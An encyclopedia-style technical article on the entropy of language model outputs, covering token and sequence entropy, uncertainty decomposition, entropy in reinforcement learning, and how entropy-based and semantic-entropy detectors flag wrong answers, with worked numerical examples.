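# Entropy of language model outputs in inference and reinforcement learning

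## What does entropy measure in a language model?

The entropy of a language model's output measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the things it could write next. Entropy is near zero when a single continuation takes almost all the probability, and it rises as more continuations share it. Claude Shannon introduced entropy in his 1948 theory of communication. Researchers use it to flag answers that may be wrong, to decide how to pick each next word, and to track how much variety a model keeps while reinforcement learning trains it to reason.

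These lines of work developed largely separately and sometimes use the same term for different quantities. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) uses "predictive entropy" to mean the spread over a single next word or word-piece. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for the spread over whole answers. For a long answer, the whole-answer figure can be a thousand times the single-word figure.

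### The next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are common words or fragments of three or four characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

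These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, adding that token to the text and running the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response.

The surprisal of a token is $-\ln p_i$, which is small for likely tokens and large for unlikely ones. Shannon entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

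$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For $K$ tokens, entropy ranges from zero to $\ln K$, and it reaches that maximum when all the tokens are equally likely.

A toy model has three candidate tokens to follow "The capital of Australia is": Canberra with a logit of 1.95, Sydney with 0.69 and Melbourne with 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats, and the entropy is their probability-weighted average, 0.80 nats. Exponentiating the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret, here $e^{0.80} \approx 2.2$. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, read it as the number of sides on a fair die that would be equally hard to predict. The toy model therefore has about 2.2 effective choices among its three tokens.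 *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) calls this quantity the "effective branching factor".

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy (nats) | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
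| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 2.8 |

Changing the temperature changes the entropy without changing the order of the three cities or anything the model has learned about Australia, so two entropy figures are comparable only if they come from the same temperature. Truncation also affects whether figures are comparable. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to some threshold and discards the rest. In the toy model, a threshold of 0.9 removes Melbourne and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.53 nats. Yang and colleagues compute their entropies after this kind of truncation, while many other papers use the full distribution.

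### From one token to a whole response

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position. Sequence entropy is the entropy of the distribution over all complete responses $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x)$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. The chain rule for entropy follows from this. Writing $H_t$ for the token entropy at position $t$,

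$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_t H_t\right]$$

In words, sequence entropy is the total token entropy that the model meets along a response, averaged over the responses it would generate.

Adding one more token to the Australian example shows this. If "Canberra" is always followed by a full stop, "Sydney" by one of two equally likely tokens, and "Melbourne" by one of four, and every response then ends, the token entropies at the second position are 0, 0.69 and 1.39 nats. The sequence entropy is the first token's entropy, 0.80 nats, plus the average of these three weighted by the cities' probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives 0.80 + 0 + 0.14 + 0.14 = 1.08 nats.

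Longer responses tend to have higher sequence entropy because the sum has more terms. The usual remedy, length normalisation, divides the entropy by the number of tokens. The two-token example then comes to 0.54 nats per token, or about 1.7 effective choices per step. Yang and colleagues call this number of choices the branching factor. They found that at the first positions of a response it could fall from 12 in a base model, trained only to predict text, to 1.2 in a version tuned to follow instructions and human preferences.

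Farquhar and colleagues normalise by length too, but they concede that there is little theoretical justification for doing so, since it assumes that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls it an ad hoc solution. An answer that makes ten doubtful claims may well deserve a higher uncertainty than one that makes a single doubtful claim, and a per-token average hides the difference.

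Cross-entropy looks almost identical on paper, and people often confuse it with entropy. It also averages the model's surprisal, but over text that someone else wrote:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human text}}\left[-\ln p(y \mid x)\right]$$

Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimises, measures how well a model predicts human text, and exponentiating its per-token average gives perplexity. Entropy measures how predictable the model's own text is. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the two in base models of up to about 70 billion parameters, on encyclopedia articles, stories and programming problems. Cross-entropy per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the human text went on, while entropy per token rose as the models' own text went on. Cao et al. favour the explanation that a model occasionally samples a rare token,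 which then derails the text that follows.

Yang and colleagues report the opposite trend, in which the branching factor usually falls over the course of a response, including in base models. Their top-p threshold of 0.9 removes many of the rare tokens to which Cao and colleagues attribute the rise. This could plausibly explain the disagreement, although the tasks also differ.

### Why sequence entropy has to be estimated

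Token entropy takes little compute, because one run of the model yields every probability in the sum. Sequence entropy takes far more, because a vocabulary of $K$ tokens allows $K^L$ possible responses of length $L$. Malinin and Gales (2020) point out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* that each response needs its own pass through the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 20, there are $10^{100}$ responses.

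Researchers therefore sample some responses and average either the responses' surprisals or each response's summed token entropies. Both methods are unbiased, meaning that they give the right answer on average over many repetitions. For surprisals, this follows directly from the definition of entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves it for summed token entropies.

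Summed token entropy varies less from sample to sample than surprisal does. In the two-token example, a sampled response has a surprisal of 0.36, 2.30 or 3.69 nats and a summed token entropy of 0.80, 1.49 or 2.19 nats. Both average 1.08 nats, but the variance of the summed token entropy is about one sixth as large, because it uses the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the model did not draw.

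*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested a general form of this trick on seven quantities, including entropy, in eight model configurations. It lowered the variance in all 56 combinations. The smallest reduction was about 1%, and the largest made each sample worth 17 ordinary ones. The gain is not guaranteed for every prompt. For KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, plain sampling had the lower variance on 1.5% of 4,096 prompts.

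An unbiased estimate can also be far from the true entropy in a typical run. In the example, seven out of ten single samples give a surprisal of 0.36 nats, a third of the true value. The unlikely responses have higher surprisals, which bring the average up to the true value. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) identifies this as the main difficulty, because improbable sentences dominate the average and a small sample may contain none of them. Farquhar and colleagues use ten samples per question.

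### Missing knowledge and open questions

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no", which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the question is whether a fair coin will land heads, these probabilities are correct and further training would not improve them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the coin as its example of aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the question or the data. If the question is whether a minor poet died before 1850, the even split reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would be removed by a reference book. The entropy is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities.

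*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that even when a model has learned the answer, its output distribution can be spread over several valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be phrased in many ways. Semantic entropy accounts for different phrasings by grouping answers by meaning, but it does not account for ambiguity. Farquhar and colleagues state that their analysis of semantic entropy does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

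How much uncertainty counts as inherent also depends on what the model sees. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated worlds in which the exact probability of each outcome can be computed. One of its memos describes a healthcare company whose probability of defaulting on its debts is 0.123. A perfect forecaster reading that memo would still have an entropy of 0.37 nats. But the hidden state of the simulated world fully determines whether the company defaults, so a longer memo could in principle reduce the entropy to zero.

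Telling the two kinds apart takes something beyond a single distribution. Malinin and Gales use an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, and subtract the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of their averaged prediction:

$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{missing knowledge}} = \underbrace{H\left[\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m p_m\right]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m H[p_m]}_{\text{inherent}}$$

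For the coin, every model assigns a probability of 0.5, so both terms equal 0.69 nats and their difference is zero. For the poet, one model may assign "yes" a probability of 1 while another assigns it 0. Their average is still an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each model alone has an entropy of zero, so the formula attributes the full 0.69 nats to missing knowledge. The method detects missing knowledge only when the models disagree. If every model in the ensemble had learned to assign 0.5 to questions about obscure poets, the formula would count their shared ignorance as inherent uncertainty.

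*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) varies the question instead of the model. It generates several clarified versions of a question and compares the answers. Disagreement among the answers suggests that the original wording was ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adjusts the uncertainty score using a separate signal of ambiguity, which helped predict errors on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Entropy by itself is best read as total uncertainty from all sources.

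### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The policy is the model's next-token distribution given the text so far. A response, or rollout, is the full text that the policy generates for a prompt, and the reward is a number that scores it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic checker supplies the reward, for example by comparing a final answer with the known solution. By 2026, RLVR had become the dominant way to train reasoning models, according to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026).

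A response's reward depends partly on how hard the prompt was. The advantage corrects for this by measuring how much better the response scored than the average response to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage from the group's rewards. It then makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely, with clipping to limit the size of each change.

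Older methods estimate the average with a second network, the critic, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as typically the same size as the policy. GRPO needs only arithmetic:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it affected the outcome. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the numerator is zero for every response, so the model learns nothing from the group.

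Policy entropy, which reinforcement learning papers plot during training, is token entropy averaged over the positions of sampled responses. Papers differ slightly in how they average. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pools all the tokens in a group of responses, so long responses count for more. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages within each response first, so all responses count equally. For example, if a 100-token response has a mean token entropy of 0.1 nats and a 900-token response has a mean of 0.3, pooling gives 0.28 and averaging by response gives 0.20.

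A model can have low entropy per token and still have high sequence entropy, which is the total over a whole response. Xu and colleagues report a policy entropy of about 0.25 nats per token for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, before training drives it towards zero (entropy collapse). That is equivalent to fewer than 1.3 effective choices per token, but over a 1,000-token response it adds up to a sequence entropy of 250 nats, or more than $10^{108}$ effective responses.

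### How researchers score detectors and models

Researchers who use entropy to detect errors usually test only whether wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones, because an entropy value such as 0.80 nats is not a probability of error. The standard score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Three right answers and two wrong ones form six right-wrong pairs, and a detector that orders five of them correctly scores 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

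Calibration is the degree to which a model's probabilities match how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example that, among the predictions to which a classifier assigns 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. A calibrated score can still be useless for detecting errors. If 30% of a model's answers are wrong, a detector that reports a 30% chance of error for every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Dai and colleagues make the same point about forecasts that always repeat the base rate. Dividing every estimate of a good detector by ten ruins its calibration but does not change its AUROC.

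Two further scores measure how well a model solves problems over several attempts. Avg@k is the mean accuracy over k sampled responses per problem. Xu and colleagues report Avg@32 on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, because a score from one attempt at each of so few problems would be very noisy. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves.

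The gap between Avg@8 and pass@8 depends on how much a model's attempts vary. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model that has an even chance of solving every problem at each attempt also has an expected Avg@8 of 50%, but its expected pass@8 is 99.6%.

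## How well does token entropy flag wrong answers?

The error detectors that need the least compute score a single response, using the probabilities the model computed while writing it. On short factual questions, they separate wrong answers from right ones moderately well, with AUROCs mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. They do worse on long text. Some published results are also too high because of how researchers decided which answers were wrong.

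### Scores from a single response

With $H_t$ for the token entropy at position $t$ and $T$ for the number of tokens, mean token entropy, maximum token entropy and length-normalised log-probability are

$$\bar H=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,\qquad H_{\max}=\max_t H_t,\qquad \bar\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls mean token entropy the simplest uncertainty estimate. Length-normalised log-probability, $\bar\ell$, uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and $e^{-\bar\ell}$ is the response's perplexity.

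Suppose a 100-token biography contains one doubtful date, where token entropy is 2 nats, and entropy is 0.1 nats everywhere else. The mean is 0.12 nats, barely above the 0.10 of a biography with no doubtful date. The maximum is 2 nats, which flags the date, but it would be just as high if the uncertain choice were an adjective. The maximum also tends to rise with length, since a longer response has more chances of a high value. Averaging dilutes log-probability too. If the model gave the date it wrote a probability of 0.4, that token's surprisal is only 0.92 nats, even before averaging over the 100 tokens.

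One remedy is to score smaller pieces of text. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, split biographies into single claims and found in preliminary tests that the maximum token entropy within a claim worked noticeably better than the average.

Averages also depend on things unrelated to correctness. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that log-probability rises steadily over the course of a response, so longer responses have higher averages. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that five reasoning models had higher certainty on punctuation, digits and mathematical symbols than on ordinary words, and on the later pieces of a split word than on its first piece. A response full of formulas can therefore look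 more certain without being more likely to be right.

### When the model doubts only the wording

Token entropy can be high when a model spreads probability over several wordings of the same fact. Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about which claim to make next and uncertainty about the fact itself. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error. The table shows all three in a made-up example answer to "Where did Marie Curie go to university?"

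| Token | Candidates and probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Surprisal (nats) | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | She 0.5, Marie 0.3, Curie 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.69 | Wording |
| studied | studied 0.6, attended 0.2, enrolled 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.51 | Wording |
| physics | physics 0.5, in 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Which claim to make |
| in | in 0.9, at 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Wording |
| Paris | Paris 0.99, Warsaw 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | The fact |
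| . | full stop 1.0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The model gives Paris a probability of 0.99, but the answer's mean token entropy is 0.51 nats and its maximum is 1.03, at the word "She". If the same model, asked about an obscure chemist, wrongly answers "Leeds." after giving Leeds a probability of 0.6 and York 0.4, the mean is 0.34 nats and the maximum is 0.67. Both scores are higher for the right answer, so they mark it as more suspect than the wrong one. Length-normalised log-probability ranks the two answers the same way.

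Real answers show the same problem. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe a model that answers a question about mass and volume with "density of an object", where "of" carries very high uncertainty. They deleted each token in turn, measured how much the sentence's meaning changed, and used that as the token's relevance to weight its surprisal. Across four chat models and two datasets, the weights raised the average AUROC only from 0.675, for the plain sum of surprisals, to 0.678. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* later found such weighting counterproductive in most settings.

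Fadeeva and colleagues had more success by changing which alternatives count. For each word, a small classifier judges whether each of the ten likeliest alternatives keeps the claim's meaning, contradicts it or does neither. Their claim-conditioned probability is

$$\mathrm{CCP}=\frac{\text{probability of alternatives that keep the meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives that keep or contradict it}}$$

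In the Curie answer, "Marie" means the same as "She", and the method ignores "in" as an alternative to "physics" because it starts a different claim. Multiplying over the words gives about 0.99 for the Curie answer and 0.6 for Leeds, so the Curie answer correctly scores higher. On English biographies from four models, the method reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.71, against 0.53 to 0.63 for maximum token entropy. It added 8% to the running time.

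Grouping sampled answers by meaning also removes some of this doubt, although according to *Semantic Uncertainty* unimportant words still influence the result too much.

### The probability of the whole answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue for dropping both the averaging and the sampling. Their starting point is that each way of scoring predictions implies its own measure of uncertainty. A penalty equal to the surprisal leads to sequence entropy, which depends on every possible response. A penalty of 0 for the model's likeliest response and 1 for any other leads to $1-\max_y p(y\mid x)$, which depends on one response only. Greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step, usually comes close to finding that response. The resulting score, G-NLL, is the sum of the surprisals along it:

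$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\max_{v}\,p(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In the two-token Australian example, greedy decoding always produces "Canberra" and a full stop, so G-NLL is 0.36 nats on every run. Estimates of the sequence entropy vary with the answers sampled.

Aichberger and colleagues tested six models on trivia, search queries and simple arithmetic. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best variant of semantic entropy and 0.677 for sequence entropy, both estimated from ten samples. On short phrases, G-NLL scored 0.83 when word overlap with a reference answer decided correctness, and 0.72 when another language model judged the same phrases. On full sentences, also judged by a model, it scored 0.62. Full sentences leave more uncertainty about wording, and G-NLL includes all of it because it sums over tokens.

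Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only the entropy at the first token that carries content. On two trivia datasets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reached an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten extra samples. The difference was significant in only three of six comparisons, so they describe the methods as performing equally well. The result depends on short answers that open with the fact, whereas the first content token in the Curie answer would be "She".

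Flagging wrong answers may not require the full next-token distribution. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka and Garnier (2025) trained a detector on the top log-probabilities that commercial interfaces typically expose, about ten per token.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) combines the mean and the maximum. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, first collect a model's answers, keep those that a judge labels correct and pool all their token entropies. This gives a reference distribution $\hat F_0(z)$, the share of tokens in correct answers with an entropy of at most $z$. For a new answer,

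$$\mathrm{CES}=\sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar H)\cdot\hat F_0(H_{\max})}$$

If an answer's mean exceeds 80% of the reference entropies and its maximum exceeds 98%, its score is $\sqrt{0.80\times0.98}\approx0.89$. The lookup puts the mean and maximum on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes scores easier to compare across models. It does not solve the wording problem, because the Curie answer has both a higher mean and a higher maximum than the Leeds answer, so no reference distribution can rank the two correctly.

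Villani and colleagues frame detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new answer's token entropies come from the reference distribution, and a CES above a chosen threshold rejects it. They prove that, under certain conditions, both kinds of error shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The proof treats the token entropies in an answer as independent draws, which they admit is not strictly true, and at realistic lengths the guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, an answer of $m$ tokens and a threshold set $\Delta$ nats above the usual mean, the bound on false alarms is

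$$\exp\left(-\frac{2m\Delta^2}{(\ln d)^2}\right)$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 128-token answer and a margin of 0.2 nats, this allows a false-alarm rate of up to 93%. Lowering that limit to 5% would require an answer of about 5,000 tokens, so the support for CES comes from the experiments.

Those experiments cover ten models, six open ones with 1 to 13 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. The eight benchmarks range from biomedical questions to school arithmetic and are BioASQ, CoQA, DROP, GSM8K, NQ-Open, SQuAD, SVAMP and TriviaQA. GPT-4.1-nano judged 500 responses for each of the 80 model-benchmark pairs. Token entropies in right and wrong answers differed significantly in 72 pairs, and in all 80 after Villani and colleagues subtracted the means, so the shape of the distribution also carries information about correctness. The differences are small, though, with the largest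 gap between the two cumulative distributions having a median of 0.10 across pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight benchmarks for two of the models. The CES row is for a version that needs no labels, because it builds the reference from all answers, right and wrong. Kernel language entropy is related to semantic entropy and uses degrees of similarity between sampled answers.

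| Detector | Responses needed | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES without labels | One | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | One | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Kernel language entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

Over all 80 pairs, CES had an average rank of 6.29 among 17 methods, close to the best average of 6.16. It did not differ significantly from the leading multi-sample methods, but the test can only detect gaps of at least 2.8 ranks. For these two models, the gain over perplexity is about 0.005.

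Villani and colleagues used the same 500 responses to build the reference and to compute the AUROC. This probably inflates the results only slightly, since the version without labels did at least as well as the one with them. They also report that CES is less effective on answers of fewer than ten tokens and cannot detect confident errors.

### How the choice of judge and the length of answers distort scores

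An AUROC is reliable only if the answers are labeled accurately. Many studies count an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, falls below a threshold such as 0.3. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of one sixth and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 0.29. This correct answer is therefore labeled wrong because it is a full sentence. Any detector that rates longer answers as more likely to be wrong then appears to have caught an error.

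Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, rescored six detectors using GPT-4o mini instead of ROUGE to judge the answers. For Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31% (they report 45.9% because they divide by the lower score). For Llama 3.1 8B, its average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725, so how much ROUGE inflates the scores depends heavily on the model. Three people also checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Of the answers ROUGE labelled wrong, 40% were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge labelled wrong. In another test, repeating the sentences of each answer four times raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 without changing the content.

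Random labelling mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* shows that flipping a share $p$ of the labels at random turns an AUROC of $A$ into $A(1-2p)+p$. With 10% of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.74, and the order of the detectors stays the same. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that the order can change when the labelling mistakes and the detector's scores share a cause, such as length. In its tests, token and character counts were competitive with real detectors when labels were based on word overlap, but came last when language models judged the answers.

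Other studies find that answer length still helps somewhat to flag wrong answers when a model judges correctness. In a test by Janiak and colleagues with five worked examples in the prompt, length scored higher than perplexity on Mistral (0.693 to 0.635) but lower on Llama (0.671 to 0.784). One reason length helps is that longer answers can actually be wrong more often. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found an error rate of 0.27 in the shortest fifth of one model's responses and 0.85 in the longest fifth.

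Correcting for length can remove useful evidence along with the bias. On mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that length normalisation lowered the AUROC of log-likelihood but raised that of self-certainty, which measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is. On one dataset, the AUROC of self-certainty rose from 0.24 to 0.71. Without normalisation, self-certainty is summed over tokens, so long answers look the most certain. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) instead regress the score on length and keep the part that length does not predict. They report consistent gains over normalised scores in translation, summarisation and question answering.

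### What holds up under fairer scoring

A modest signal remains after these corrections. With a language model as judge, G-NLL still averaged 0.72 on short answers, and CES beat response length in 85% of comparisons, so length alone does not explain the results. Gabriel and Wang, who also used a model as judge, found that after accounting for correctness, the correlation between their score and answer length was close to zero on one dataset and at most 0.18 in absolute value on the other.

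Claims that one detector is better than another are less secure. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* found that an AUROC based on a single judge can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is larger than most of the gaps between detectors described here. Averaging over four judges roughly halves that deviation. Perplexity ranked among the top three detectors in 12.5% of question-answering tests, but this rose to 44% with the most favourable way of labelling answers.

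The remaining signal may also depend more on the question than on the answer. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are right and all ten get a certainty of 1, while one response to the hard question is right and all ten get a certainty of 0. The AUROC over all twenty responses is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. Most tests of detectors use one answer per question, so they cannot separate a detector's ability to identify wrong answers to a given question from its ability to identify hard questions.

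Zhou and colleagues tested entropy averaged over the whole response on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It was better at identifying questions that a model tends to get wrong than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For four of the five models, its ability to separate those responses was near or below chance. Average entropy is therefore more useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person or a search engine than for choosing among several attempts. In those four models, scoring only the final answer's tokens with a related measure of certainty separated right from wrong attempts better than scoring the full reasoning did.

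## How does semantic entropy measure uncertainty about meaning?

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the meanings of a model's answers, with different wordings of the same meaning counted together. To estimate it, researchers ask a model the same question about ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing and compute the entropy over the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024. In their tests, it flagged wrong answers clearly better than the entropy of the wordings did. In 2026 comparisons on newer models, it ranked much lower.

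*Semantic Uncertainty* motivates the measure with an example in which a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94 nats, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33 nats because the model now names Paris 90% of the time.

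### Confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues target only confabulations, a narrower category than "hallucination", which people now use for almost every kind of false output. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not, even though the instructions are identical.

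Asking a model the same question again is therefore a natural test for confabulation. Errors learned from bad training data tend to recur, and Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method will not catch such consistent mistakes.

### Sampling and grouping the answers

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1, using top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 and drawing only from the 50 most likely tokens. They also generate one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt, and a judge marks only this answer right or wrong. Semantic entropy is therefore a score for the question. It is the same for every answer to that question, so it cannot by itself pick the best of several attempts.

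*Semantic Uncertainty* found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best in its tests. Lower temperatures produced answers with too little variety, and higher ones made the answers less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues report that their version of semantic entropy is not very sensitive to the sampling settings.

The next step is to decide which answers mean the same thing. Two answers go into the same semantic cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model judges this by labelling each ordered pair of answers as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The model also takes the question as input, because "Paris" on its own does not assert anything.

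*Semantic Uncertainty* used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge entailment. In a manual check of 300 answers, its grouping of answers by meaning was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on questions about a given passage. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with people's.

The algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing cluster. The answer joins the first cluster that matches, or starts a new one if none does. This usually takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair of answers, which would take 45 for ten answers. If seven of the ten answers are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne, and the cities first appear in that order, the algorithm makes 11 comparisons.

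This shortcut assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's judgements may not be transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

Requiring entailment in both directions can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method failed on the question of when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. If two of three answers give the full date and one gives only the year, the semantic entropy is 0.64 nats, although the answers do not conflict.

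The system can also mistakenly group answers that differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. They recommend checking real examples before relying on the method, since how finely to divide meanings depends on what the question is for.

### From clusters to a number

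The simplest estimate uses only the size of each cluster. If $n_i$ of $M$ sampled answers fall into cluster $C_i$, discrete semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{discrete}}=-\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M}\ln\frac{n_i}{M}$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to "What is the capital of Australia?"

| Meaning | Examples of wording | Answers | Share | Contribution to entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
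| Canberra | "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | "Sydney", "That would be Sydney" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The contributions add up to 0.80 nats, or about 2.2 effective meanings. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, or ten effective answers. If all ten answers named Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 2.30 nats.

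The difference between the two figures is the uncertainty about wording. Each response $Y$ belongs to exactly one meaning $C$, so the chain rule for entropy splits sequence entropy into two parts:

$$H(Y\mid x)=\underbrace{H(C\mid x)}_{\text{meaning}}+\underbrace{H(Y\mid C,x)}_{\text{wording}}$$

In the example, once the meaning is fixed, the wording has an entropy of $\ln 7$ for Canberra, $\ln 2$ for Sydney and zero for Melbourne. The average of these, weighted by the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, is 1.50 nats. Adding the semantic entropy of 0.80 nats gives the total entropy of 2.30 nats.

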